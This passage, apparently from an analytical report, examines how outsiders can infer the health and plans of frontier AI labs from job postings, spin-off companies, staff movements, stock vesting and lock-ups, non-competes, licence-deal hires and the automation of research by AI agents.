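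*Noise is Signal* (2026) offers some support for paying attention to unusual job postings. It picked out advertisements from the third quarter of 2024 that didn't fit any established group, and ranked the kinds of work most likely to become new occupations. By early 2025, four of the top five had formed stable groups of their own. Five is a small sample, and a stable group shows only that employers kept advertising for such people, not that their projects succeeded.

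The absence of a job posting is weaker evidence than its presence. A lab may recruit quietly, buy a team or already have the staff. The analyst may also have misclassified the listings, as happened when Lindsay counted no hardware jobs at OpenAI. A worse mistake in the May count was to conclude from a single go-to-market job at DeepMind that the lab "isn't trying to win enterprise revenue", although Google's own sales force sells Gemini.

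The May count also attributes Anthropic's openings in safety, legal and related work to the demands of large customers rather than idealism. A list of jobs cannot establish this, because a lab with either motive would post the same jobs.

It is unclear how often job postings have revealed a product before it was publicly known. Neither Denain and Hutcheson nor Lindsay checked earlier inferences against later releases. Most of their best clues correctly pointed to real projects, but those projects were already public. OpenAI had announced in May 2025 that it was buying io, former Apple designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up, and in October 2025 that it was developing chips with Broadcom. It had also announced its jobs platform months before Denain and Hutcheson found a job posting for it. DeepMind had released its Gemini Robotics models in 2025.

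Job postings added details about OpenAI's device, such as its camera, before the company had shown the device to anyone. By early September OpenAI was also looking for two specialists in device safety and risk operations, as well as more camera and connectivity engineers. These openings are good evidence that the project was continuing and that OpenAI was preparing for customers to use the device, though companies sometimes cancel products at that stage.

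Lindsay's forecasts for the following six to twelve months included a hardware reveal at OpenAI and surging revenue at Anthropic. The revenue forecast was right, but Anthropic's revenue was already growing quickly when Lindsay wrote, so most informed people would have predicted the same without looking at job postings.

Postings are least informative about how a lab divides its existing researchers between projects, because managers can move people without advertising. Lindsay found just seven research openings at OpenAI and suggested three explanations: the teams were full, the lab was hiring privately, or "the research phase is over and it's time to ship". Lindsay thought the 31 openings in product engineering favoured the last explanation. By September, OpenAI had eight openings for post-training agents alone, one more than Lindsay had found across all its research teams.

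## Companies founded by former staff

Unlike job postings, a spin-off can sometimes show which ideas a lab has turned down. Its founders have to tell investors what they want to build, and that may be something their old employer wouldn't support. But people also leave labs that treated them well, after learning how a research company works and meeting investors who will fund another one. Economists have studied both explanations in older industries. The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the parent, meaning the company the founders left.

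### Leaving over a rejected idea

Klepper and Thompson (2009) argue in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* that many people start rival companies because they have lost an argument at work. Their examples come from the car, semiconductor and laser industries. In 1906 the head of sales and the chief engineer of Olds Motor Works left to start a car company after the owners withdrew support for their new four-cylinder model at the last minute. At the laser maker Spectra-Physics, a research manager saw more promise in shrinking one of the company's lasers than the company did, and left to found Uniphase, whose small lasers led to hand-held scanners.

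Spin-offs are a bad sign for the parent company if they usually form because its managers misjudge good ideas and the people who had those ideas leave to compete with it.

Klepper and Thompson turn the story into a mathematical model. A company chooses a strategy, x, without knowing the best one, θ, and its value is

value = A − (x − θ)²

where A is the most it could be worth. Each manager has an estimate of θ, and the company follows a weighted average of these estimates. A manager leaves to start a new company when

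(own estimate − x)² ≥ k

where k is the cost of starting one. Managers tell each other their estimates, so most disagreements disappear. One lasts only when a manager has better information than the others and they don't realise it.

In an invented example, one researcher's estimate is 10, everyone else's is 0, and k is 50. If the researcher has 40% of the influence, the company's strategy is 4. The gap is 6 and its square is 36, which is less than k, so the researcher stays. If a new boss cuts that influence to 20%, the strategy moves to 2, the squared gap rises to 64, which is more than k, and the researcher leaves. This fits a pattern in the studies that Klepper and Thompson reviewed, in which spin-offs became more common around takeovers and changes of chief executive.

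The researcher would also have left if k had fallen from 50 to 30, even with their influence intact. When investors offer a billion dollars in a company's first funding round, k is presumably very low, so a mild disagreement may be enough to make a researcher leave.

Even in this model, good companies can produce spin-offs. The manager with better information improves the parent's decisions before leaving, so companies that produce spin-offs do better than others over their whole lives. Their performance tends to fall before the spin-off's founders leave, because the disagreement and the bad decisions have the same cause. In the paper's simulations, most spin-offs still came from parents that were outperforming companies without spin-offs.

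The case histories rely partly on the founders' own testimony, and founders have an obvious reason to say that their old bosses failed to see good opportunities. The paper also concentrates on prominent spin-offs, which leaves out most cases where the parent company was right to reject the idea. Disputes at work are also often about something other than technology. Klepper and Thompson attribute only five of the 13 leading Silicon Valley chip spin-offs they list to strategic disagreements, all of them over technology. The others began with personal tensions or conflicts over management or stock options.

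### Strong companies as training grounds

Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein (2005), in *Entrepreneurial Spawning*, tested an explanation more flattering to the former employer. In what they call the Fairchild view, people at young, entrepreneurial companies learn how to start their own and meet investors, suppliers and customers. Such companies may also attract people who like taking risks. In the alternative, the Xerox view, large bureaucratic companies drive inventors away by refusing to fund their ideas. Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory invented much of the technology behind the personal computer, but other companies made most of the money from it.

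The study covered 15,297 founders and early executives at 5,112 start-ups that raised venture capital between 1986 and 1999. It traced those who came from public companies back to their last employer. After allowing for size and patents, companies that had once been venture-backed produced about 23% more start-ups than others. Being in Silicon Valley added about 38%, and having a single line of business added about 20%. Gompers and colleagues concluded that the Fairchild view better explained the differences between companies. On that view, many spin-offs are a good sign, because they come from having capable, well-connected staff.

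They could not separate the possible reasons for this. A company may teach people to be founders, or future founders may prefer to work there. Either way, a lab with many spin-offs probably hires talented people, but it would deserve much credit for the spin-offs only if it taught their founders.

Fairchild Semiconductor shows how little a count of spin-offs alone can reveal about the parent company's health. Gompers and colleagues cite a history in which at least 23 of the 67 companies that entered the semiconductor industry between 1957 and 1976 had a founder from Fairchild. They see the company as a training ground for entrepreneurs. Klepper and Thompson, who count 24 spin-offs, describe frustrated managers, a distant owner and new products that never reached the market. Both descriptions are accurate, because Fairchild was both an industry leader and in decline when Intel's founders left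 in 1968.

The two papers agree more than their theories suggest. Both found that better or more entrepreneurial companies produce more spin-offs, and both found some connection between spin-offs and a parent that is losing momentum. When Gompers and colleagues followed the same companies from year to year, they found more start-ups when a company's sales growth was low by its own standards. The effect was tiny. Moving from fairly slow growth to fairly fast growth (the 25th to the 75th percentile) reduced their measure of start-ups by less than 5%, although uncertain founding dates may have hidden a larger effect.

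A lab that produces more spin-offs than its rivals is probably strong, but an increase in a lab's own spin-offs over time is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Both comparisons have to account for differences in headcount.

### Spin-offs per 1,000 staff-years

A staff-year is one person's employment for one year. The spin-off rate is

rate = 1,000 × spin-offs / staff-years

A lab that averages 5,000 staff over two years accumulates 10,000 staff-years, so ten spin-offs give it a rate of 1 per 1,000 staff-years. A lab that averages 500 staff and has three spin-offs in the same period has a rate of 3, although the bigger lab will be in the news more often.

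The headcounts in Anthropic's stock-market filing allow a rough estimate of its spin-off rate. If the company grew at a steady percentage rate from 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, it accumulated about 4,400 staff-years. Two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil during that period, which gives a rate of about 0.23 spin-offs per 1,000 staff-years. Any other spin-offs would raise it.

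Gompers and colleagues found that public companies with between 1,001 and 10,000 employees produced 4.7 venture-backed start-ups a year per million employees, or 0.0047 per 1,000 staff-years. Anthropic's rate is nearly 50 times that. But this is a rough benchmark that includes shops and banks, in a period when venture capital was much scarcer, so the gap is mostly due to differences in industry and period. Anthropic's rate is also based on only one start-up, so chance alone makes it compatible with a true rate from under 0.01 to about 1.3 per 1,000 staff-years.

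Rates also depend on a company's size and age. In the same benchmark, companies with 100 employees or fewer produced about seven times as many start-ups per employee as those with 1,001 to 10,000. Anthropic's rate could fall as it grows, even if it treats new ideas the same way. In several of the industries that Klepper and Thompson reviewed, the rate rose until a company was about 14 years old and then declined. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and the younger Anthropic haven't reached that age, so if they follow this pattern, both should produce more spin-offs whatever their condition.

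Dividing the number of spin-offs by research staff alone would be better than dividing by all staff, since research staff start most of the companies that interest outsiders. If all staff are counted, hiring 1,000 salespeople lowers a lab's spin-off rate even if the lab retains no more researchers.

### Who counts as a founder

David Silver's London company Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence, shows how uncertain the numerator can be. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took on six more "cofounders" in September 2026, months after its launch. Four came from DeepMind, one from the AI company InstaDeep, and one from Flying Fish, a venture capital firm that had invested in Ineffable. They were called cofounders but did not found the company, as the headline of Constantin's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did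 not found it* (2026) points out.

British company records show that the investor Geordie Rose set up the company in November 2025 and that Silver became a director only in January 2026, after officially leaving DeepMind. A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get started, and that Silver does not consider Rose a cofounder.

An analyst could therefore count zero founders from DeepMind (by who registered the company), one (by who started it in practice) or five (by job title). Counting companies instead of people avoids most of this ambiguity. Ineffable then counts as one DeepMind spin-off, if we make the reasonable assumption that Silver founded it.

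Anyone who counts people needs to use the same rule for every company. Jeff Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that his company, Discovery Loop, has four founders and a "founding team" of 43. Counts of Anthropic's founders also differ. The usual count is seven, but Keenable's *Two founder factories*, a page compiled by software, puts the number who left OpenAI to found it at eight.

Periodic Labs has founders from both OpenAI and DeepMind. It's fair to count a company like this once for each lab, but the labs' totals will then add up to more than the number of companies.

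Some prominent new AI labs aren't spin-offs. Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin founded Noeri, which raised $110 million from backers including Menlo and Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). A rise in the number of new labs may partly reflect professors leaving universities.

### Late announcements and easy money

Dating a spin-off is as hard as identifying its founders. Ineffable would count as a 2025 company by its registration, but as a 2026 company by Silver's departure, its funding or its cofounders' arrival. The departure date is the most useful because that is when the lab lost somebody.

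Outsiders often learn about a spin-off long after its founders leave the lab, so counts for recent years are too low. If 60% of spin-offs become publicly known within a year of the founders' departure and 90% within two, a lab with a steady spin-off rate of 1 will appear to have fallen from 0.9 the year before last to 0.6 last year. Waiting two years would remove most of the error, but the figure would then be less useful to investors.

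Many lists include a company only once it has raised money, which adds to the delay. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was leaving to start a drug-discovery company. According to Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, the company was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation but had no name or product. A list of completed funding rounds would have left it out. Gompers and colleagues' database similarly excluded companies whose early money came only from individuals or corporations. Founders who fund their own companies, or who fail before finding a backer, tend never to appear in such records.

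The supply of money is a bigger problem, because it can raise the spin-off rate at every lab at once. One remedy is to divide a lab's rate by the rate for all frontier labs together. If a lab goes from 0.5 to 2 while the combined rate goes from 0.4 to 1.6, its relative rate is 1.25 both times, so the rise needs no explanation specific to that lab. This works only if investors are equally keen on people from every lab, and they may not be. Leiphone reported in *Jeff Dean 创业路演 PPT，惊现 34 位创始人，谷歌系人才占领半壁江山* (August 2026) that Dean's pitch deck listed 34 company founders with a background at Google. Dean was using earlier spin-offs as a credential, so one successful group of founders may well make it easier for the next group from the same employer to leave.

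### The size of the wave

The most quoted totals come from an undated page, apparently from 2026, by Radical Ventures, a Canadian venture capital firm. The firm counts more than 40 "neolabs", start-ups pursuing long-term technical breakthroughs in AI, and puts their funding at $40 billion. More than 40 of the founders came from DeepMind, which is more than came from the other three frontier labs in the comparison combined.

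Radical benefits financially if people see neolabs as a large and growing category, though that doesn't make the count wrong. According to Dean, Radical and Khosla Ventures led Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round. Radical's page also names 15 other model companies it has backed and invites founders of neolabs to get in touch.

Radical's count includes founders from universities, so it covers more than spin-offs. The amount raised also depends on the definition, since the same page attributes only $15 billion to neolabs that pursue general intelligence. Radical describes the $40 billion as three years of fundraising but dates the start of the wave to June 2024, less than three years ago.

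Radical puts the neolabs' fundraising in the last year at about seven times the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised before ChatGPT. That is about $37 billion, more than 90% of all the money they have raised, and about $26 billion of it came in the last two quarters. A researcher with the same complaint about the same lab was far less likely to get funding in early 2024, when all model companies outside the frontier labs combined were raising less than $1 billion a quarter.

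Sources without investments in these companies provide weaker evidence. Keenable's *90 new AI labs in five years* lists 90 labs founded between 2022 and September 2, 2026, with a peak of 25 in 2024, but 44 of the entries rest on a single web page. The peak may not be real, because 2026 was incomplete and some recent companies were probably still secret. If it is real, investors have been putting much more money into companies without leading more people to found them, and the supply of money would explain the number of spin-offs less well than it seems to.

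*The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 start-ups founded by former OpenAI employees, but only those it considers major. According to Claw Times, a site of doubtful reliability, CNBC cited figures from the data firm Dealroom showing that investors had put $18.8 billion into AI start-ups founded since the beginning of 2025. That total covers all AI start-ups, not just those founded by former staff of frontier labs. Epoch AI's database, described in *Leading AI companies*, includes AI companies' staff numbers, which could serve as denominators for a spin-off rate. Calculating the rate would also require a checked list of spin-offs, which no independent source seems to have published.

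### Comparing the founders' plans with the parent's

If people leave because a lab rejected their ideas, their new company should be doing something the lab wouldn't do. If its plans are much the same as the lab's, the training explanation or a dispute about pay or management fits better.

| Company | Parent | What it works on | Main difference from the parent | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
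| AMI Labs | Meta | World models | Different kind of model | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | Reinforcement learning | Return to an older approach | $1.1 billion |
| Discovery Loop | Google DeepMind | AI for machine learning, science and engineering | Narrower focus | $1.2 billion |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | AI that improves AI | Who can buy it | $200 million |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | Safe superintelligence | No earlier products | $1 billion in its first months |
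| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | General-purpose models | Little | billions |

AMI Labs is the clearest case of a founder pursuing a different plan. Its co-founder Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and had long argued for world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment instead of the next word in a text. Daily AI Bites, not a strong source, reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Radical Ventures also lists AMI among the companies that raised billion-dollar rounds.

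Meta's best-known models, the Llama series, are language models, so LeCun probably didn't expect Meta to back world models on the scale he thought they deserved. This disagreement had been public for years. His departure is evidence of how much it mattered to him, but it doesn't establish that Meta had stopped working on world models, let alone that Meta was wrong to prefer language models.

Ineffable's plan to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, is closer to an old plan of DeepMind's. DeepMind used the method in 2019 for AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II, and Silver and three of the new cofounders worked on that project. Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* that many spin-offs exist to continue old ideas that their parents are abandoning. Ineffable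 looks like an example, with a group of AlphaStar researchers raising $1.1 billion to pursue reinforcement learning while DeepMind concentrates on Gemini.

But DeepMind hadn't given up on reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, one of the four, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. He did so in 2025, presumably while still at DeepMind. Google also agreed to provide Ineffable with computing power through its cloud business, in a partnership that Kahn dates to July 2026. Ineffable's founding suggests only that reinforcement learning was no longer central to DeepMind's plans.

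Emulate is similar. Its founders worked at DeepMind on Genie, a world model, and in September 2026 they were in talks to raise up to $700 million to continue with world models, as Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. Their choice of subject doesn't show whether DeepMind was giving them too little computing power or was generous but investors offered more.

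Discovery Loop fits the theory of rejected ideas less well than its founders' prominence might suggest. Dean describes the goal as AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering, all of which Google works on. In the same year, Zeki Data reported that DeepMind was gaining ground in machine learning for science. Dean puts more emphasis on having a small team with plenty of computing power and the freedom to build quickly. Dean says the company is at least ten times as productive per person as other places, on metrics the announcement doesn't name.

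Alphabet also invested in the round. It probably wouldn't have done so if it thought the founders' ideas were worthless, though it may simply want a share of whatever four of its best engineers do next. The founding is decent evidence that they preferred to work outside Google, but it does little to show that Google had turned against their subject, even if many at DeepMind were complaining about the push on Gemini when the four left.

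Mirendil's founders left Anthropic after barely a year. They raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation to sell self-improving AI research to everyone, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). Kahn describes the use of AI to automate AI research as a major focus of the frontier companies, so the founders' technical interests were widely shared. They seem to differ from the frontier labs commercially, over who should be able to buy the results. It's also unclear how much Anthropic influenced them, since they had spent most of their careers elsewhere. A count that assigns founders to their last employer, as Gompers and colleagues' does, still gives Anthropic all the credit or blame for them.

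Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". OpenAI by then had a large chatbot business. Within four months the new company had raised $1 billion, and less than a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, according to Radical Ventures, though it still had no public roadmap. The founders' stated aim suggests that they objected to building other products along the way. Without a roadmap, outsiders cannot tell whether they also disagreed with OpenAI about how to train models.

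Of the companies founded by former staff, Thinking Machines Lab is the least informative about research at its parent, OpenAI. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it with colleagues including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It raised billions before it had a product. Fortune (2026) places it among new labs that build general-purpose models in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and some of its staff have since returned to OpenAI. People who leave to do similar work may have disliked the management, wanted a larger share of the profits or thought they could do it better. The company also seems to have fewer former lab leaders than the presence of Murati and Schulman suggests. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, could confirm only about five to nine people there who had held senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

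At the other extreme, some founders start businesses that a lab would have had little reason to enter. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science work, founded Warp Sciences to build an automated American laboratory for drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China. It raised $215 million at an $865 million valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Gompers and colleagues found that venture-backed companies and those in Silicon Valley tended to produce start-ups outside their main business, possibly because they were good at staying focused. OpenAI could have liked Weil's plan and still not wanted to run a chemistry laboratory.

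Investors' preferences make all these comparisons less reliable. Radical writes that a neolab hoping to reach the frontier needs a "differentiated research bet", and a founder who promised to repeat OpenAI's work with less money would have trouble raising a billion dollars unless they were as well known as Murati. Founders therefore have a reason to exaggerate how far they disagree with their old lab. The lab's later staffing decisions are better evidence of why they left. If it reassigns the rest of the team and stops advertising jobs in that field, the founders were probably right that it had lost interest. If it hires replacements, they probably left for other reasons.

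## Pay, contracts, acquisitions and automation as other explanations

Rivals' offers, unvested shares, contracts, acquisitions and automation can all change a lab's staffing figures even when the lab has not changed. These factors usually affect some staff more than others or begin on a known date, so an analyst has a fair chance of spotting them by breaking down the totals by staff group and date.

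### Meta's recruiting drive of 2025

In June and July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally approached many researchers to staff a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could get packages of that size. The true figures are uncertain because Altman had a reason to suggest that Meta was attracting people only with money, and Meta had a reason to keep future candidates' expectations down.

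Altman also said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. On June 30 Zuckerberg announced 11 recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

Meta's hiring of seven people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic may partly reflect the labs' sizes. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees at the time, and Anthropic had roughly 1,500 if it grew at a steady rate. If Meta had picked eight people at random from the two labs, at least seven would have come from OpenAI about one time in five. Meta didn't pick at random, and it may have made far more offers at one lab than at the other. The share of people who turned Meta down would be much better evidence of staff confidence, but outsiders mostly see the offers that people accepted.

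When many people leave a lab for the same company at once, their exits are usually better evidence about that company than about the lab. Suppose a lab normally loses eight people a month, then loses 20 in one month, including 12 to the same company. Exits to other employers, at eight, are no higher than the usual total. If the lab had become a worse place to work, those exits should have risen too, because unhappy people don't all want the same new job. An analyst should therefore split departures by destination and check whether the same company was hiring from other labs at the time. This test is imperfect because a clever recruiter will approach people who are already unhappy.

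Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said that Anthropic pays people by level and doesn't bargain with individuals, and that it would be unfair to pay someone far more than an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had approached them. Anthropic's low departures that summer are therefore more informative than the same number would have been at a lab that matched every offer. But its employees had another financial reason to stay, since the company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September.

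Meta's hiring drive also raised its count of arrivals, and in October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Zeki's ratio of three arrivals per departure for that year therefore combines the hiring drive and the layoffs, which quarterly figures would separate.

### Shares and the Anthropic listing

Technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property in stages, often over four years. Someone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares. Suppose a researcher receives a $400,000 grant that vests evenly over four years, and the share price rises tenfold in the first two. The unvested half is then worth $2 million, and a rival would have to offer about that much just to make up for the loss.

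Many stock grants also have a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. Exits tend to be rare just before the cliff and more common just after it. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was dropping its six-month cliff for new employees. They can now leave within months and keep some stock, so more early exits would be weak evidence that the workplace had become worse.

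Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which gives staff another reason to wait for a listing. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees had already sold part of their holdings privately. They therefore had less reason to wait than colleagues who had sold nothing.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Lock-up agreements limit how soon existing holders can sell, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the schedule given in the prospectus.

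| Date | Shares newly eligible for sale |
|---|---|
| First trading day | up to 315 million, held by non-founder directors and officers, current and former employees, and consultants |
| December 15, 2026 | up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares become available for sale after each earnings report until holders can sell all of them. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares obtainable through options and other rights, so nearly four-fifths will still be locked after the releases in the table.

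The later releases don't show how much staff can sell because they include Class N shares, which belong mainly to strategic business partners according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The first release is easier to interpret because draft terms described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) let the group sell at most 10% of its locked-up securities. If the 315 million shares are that 10%, the group held about 3.15 billion, worth roughly $260 billion at the offer price of $83, before the cost of exercising any options. Early employees presumably hold far more of this than the thousands who joined in 2026.

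The first-day rule also covered former employees, so someone who had resigned in October could apparently sell vested shares on much the same terms as someone who stayed until these dates. Vesting is a stronger reason to stay. At many private companies, stock units vest fully only once the company lists. Options often expire about 90 days after an employee leaves, and exercising them can mean paying for the shares, and tax on them, before they can be sold. If Anthropic's terms were similar, leaving before the listing could have been expensive.

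After the listing, people can turn vested shares into cash, and some will have enough to retire or start a company. Departures may therefore be unusually low before a listing and unusually high after it, even if staff feel the same about the lab. Suppose a lab hires 600 people a year and would normally lose 100. If half of those 100 put off leaving until after the listing, it loses 50 people in the year before and 150 in the year after. Its ratio of arrivals to departures falls from 12 to 4, but the ratio over both years is 6, the same as it would have been without a listing.

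A wave of exits by early staff at Anthropic might hardly show in its total headcount. At most 940 of its 5,300 employees in September 2026 were there at the end of 2024. If a fifth of those 940 left within a year, Anthropic would lose 188 people, or 3.5% of its workforce. But they would be a fifth of the people with the longest experience of training its models, so the loss would be much more serious than its size implies.

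The best check is to compare early employees with recent hires, who have little to sell. If exits rise only among early employees, and mostly in the weeks after they can sell, wealth is the likely cause. If recent hires leave faster as well, something else is probably wrong. Only the first release date had passed by early December 2026, far too recently for profile data to show an effect.

The effect may also be hard to date. *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO*, a weak source, cites a report by The Information that Anthropic may require staff to sell shares through preset plans. US rules impose a waiting period between adopting such a plan and the first sale, so these plans would spread staff sales over more dates. A long fall in the share price would also make unvested shares less of a reason to stay. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading but had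 fallen to $88.30 by the close on Friday, November 20.

Stock market listings also affect hiring. Axios noted in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI could attract researchers with shares in companies about to go public, which might rise in value more than shares in rivals that were already listed. Anthropic has now listed and lost this advantage, while OpenAI keeps it until it lists. If fewer people move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2027, this difference will be a plausible reason, and an analyst could test it by checking whether moves from Google to Anthropic fell at the same time.

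### Notice periods and non-competes

British employers can use garden leave or a non-compete clause to make people wait before joining a rival. An employee on garden leave stays employed on full pay but spends the notice period at home, while a non-compete applies after the job ends. California courts won't enforce non-competes against employees, so most researchers who leave OpenAI or Anthropic can start at a rival almost immediately.

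DeepMind's non-competes last six to 12 months, so departures appear late in any data set that dates a move by the start of the next job. In spring 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week about escaping their notice periods and non-competes. His account is not neutral, because he worked for a competitor and urged people not to sign such contracts, but it fits the other reports.

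Suppose ten researchers resign from a lab every month, and the lab begins requiring all new leavers to wait six months before starting another job. Once earlier leavers have started their new jobs, the data will show no departures for six months, then ten a month again. An analyst would see retention improve and then suddenly worsen, even though the same number resigned every month. After that, the counts are accurate but six months late, so if resignations double in January, recorded departures double in July.

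Garden leave also makes official headcounts overstate how many people are working at a lab. If 100 people leave each year and each spends six months on garden leave, about 50 people on the payroll at any time are doing no work for the lab.

Non-competes should reduce moves from DeepMind to Anthropic more than the reverse, but SignalFire found that nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. Without non-competes, the flow would have been even more one-sided, unless few of the engineers SignalFire tracked had them.

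An analyst can detect the delay by comparing the gap between jobs for DeepMind leavers in London and in California. A London gap six months longer would be good evidence that contracts are responsible. The dates of public announcements also help. The British government consulted in late 2025 on limiting or banning non-competes. A ban that covered existing contracts would let everyone who was waiting start new jobs at once, causing a jump in recorded departures.

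### Licence deals and returning staff

Sometimes a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires the people who built it, while the start-up continues to exist. Google did this with Character.AI, a chatbot company, in August 2024. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, returned with his co-founder and about 30 of the start-up's roughly 130 employees. Critics see such deals as a way to avoid the regulatory review that a full acquisition might bring.

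In profile data, Google's deal with Character.AI looks like about 30 ordinary hires. This raises Google's arrivals and makes Character.AI look as if it lost a quarter of its staff to a rival. But most of these people did not choose Google over other employers in the usual way. Their managers and investors had agreed a deal, and the alternative was to stay at a company that had just lost its founders. Nvidia's 2026 hiring of the Essential AI team, including Ashish Vaswani, who co-wrote the transformer paper, would cause the same problem. Analysts can find these deals by looking for groups who moved from the same small employer to the same large one in the same month, and can then report ratios with and without those moves.

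A deal like this can also lead to departures later, because buyers often pay the people they bring in to stay for a set time. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, about 22 months after returning, so he would count as a loss in Google's two-year retention rate. It isn't public whether any payment to him ended around then. If other members of the Character.AI team left at about the same time, the terms of the deal would be a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of faith in DeepMind.

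Barret Zoph's career shows even more clearly how one person can inflate the counts. Zoph left OpenAI in 2024, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, left it in January 2026 and rejoined OpenAI. By June, Axios reported, Zoph was leaving OpenAI again. In under two years, these moves added two departures and one arrival to OpenAI's counts, one arrival and one departure to Thinking Machines' counts, and one name to the list of OpenAI's spin-off founders. An analyst who read each OpenAI departure as a separate loss would count Zoph as two lost researchers.

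The remedy is to give every person an identifier and compare where each one worked at the start and end of the period. From mid-2024 to mid-2026, this gives OpenAI a net loss of one person. However, it hides the return, and returns are useful evidence. In August 2025, two researchers left Meta's new unit after less than a month and returned to OpenAI. When people go back that quickly, the new employer probably disappointed them, and their original departure was weaker evidence against the old employer than it seemed. A separate count of returning staff would preserve this information.

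### When AI does more of the work

Slower hiring normally suggests that a lab is short of money or ambition. It could also mean that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now do work that the lab would once have hired people to do. The lab would then post fewer jobs and hire fewer people, which would lower its ratio of arrivals to departures.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, measured 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents finished tasks without help. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person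 two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported.

These numbers don't mean that OpenAI needs 46% fewer researchers. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and an agent may achieve much less in an hour than a researcher does. Even if agents took over 46% of all research work, each researcher could at best do about 1.85 times as much as before, and the lab might use the extra capacity to run more experiments with the same staff. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, which would be a reason to hire more people for them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company says "humans are still central to AI development".

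Accounts of OpenAI's hiring plans are inconsistent. Altman said in January 2026 that the company planned to slow its headcount growth dramatically because it expected to do more with fewer people. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI's careers page listed about 700 openings in March and 781 in early September, so automation had not yet reduced the number of jobs it advertised.

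Anthropic provides better evidence that automation has changed hiring, at least for junior staff. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The timing is also consistent with this explanation. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the company's study as finding that junior postings had fallen particularly sharply since December 2025, and 华尔街见闻 reports that core technical teams began discussing their lower demand for juniors in January 2026.

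Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors fell from 21% of the company's technical staff to 14%, but their number grew by more than 80% because the workforce tripled. If the company had 1,000 employees in early 2025, 61% of them technical, about 128 were junior technical staff. After the workforce tripled and the technical share fell to 56%, there would be about 235. Junior hiring can fall while the number of juniors rises, because most earlier hires are still there. Juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, so the company hired fewer of them unless its technical hiring at least tripled.

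Other causes could have contributed. A company about to list its shares can attract experienced people who would not have joined a small start-up, and it may prefer them. The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found a large rise in the amount of code the adopters wrote. But according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption wasn't random, so engineers may have turned to agents when they had more code to write. Anthropic also sells these agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before the listing.

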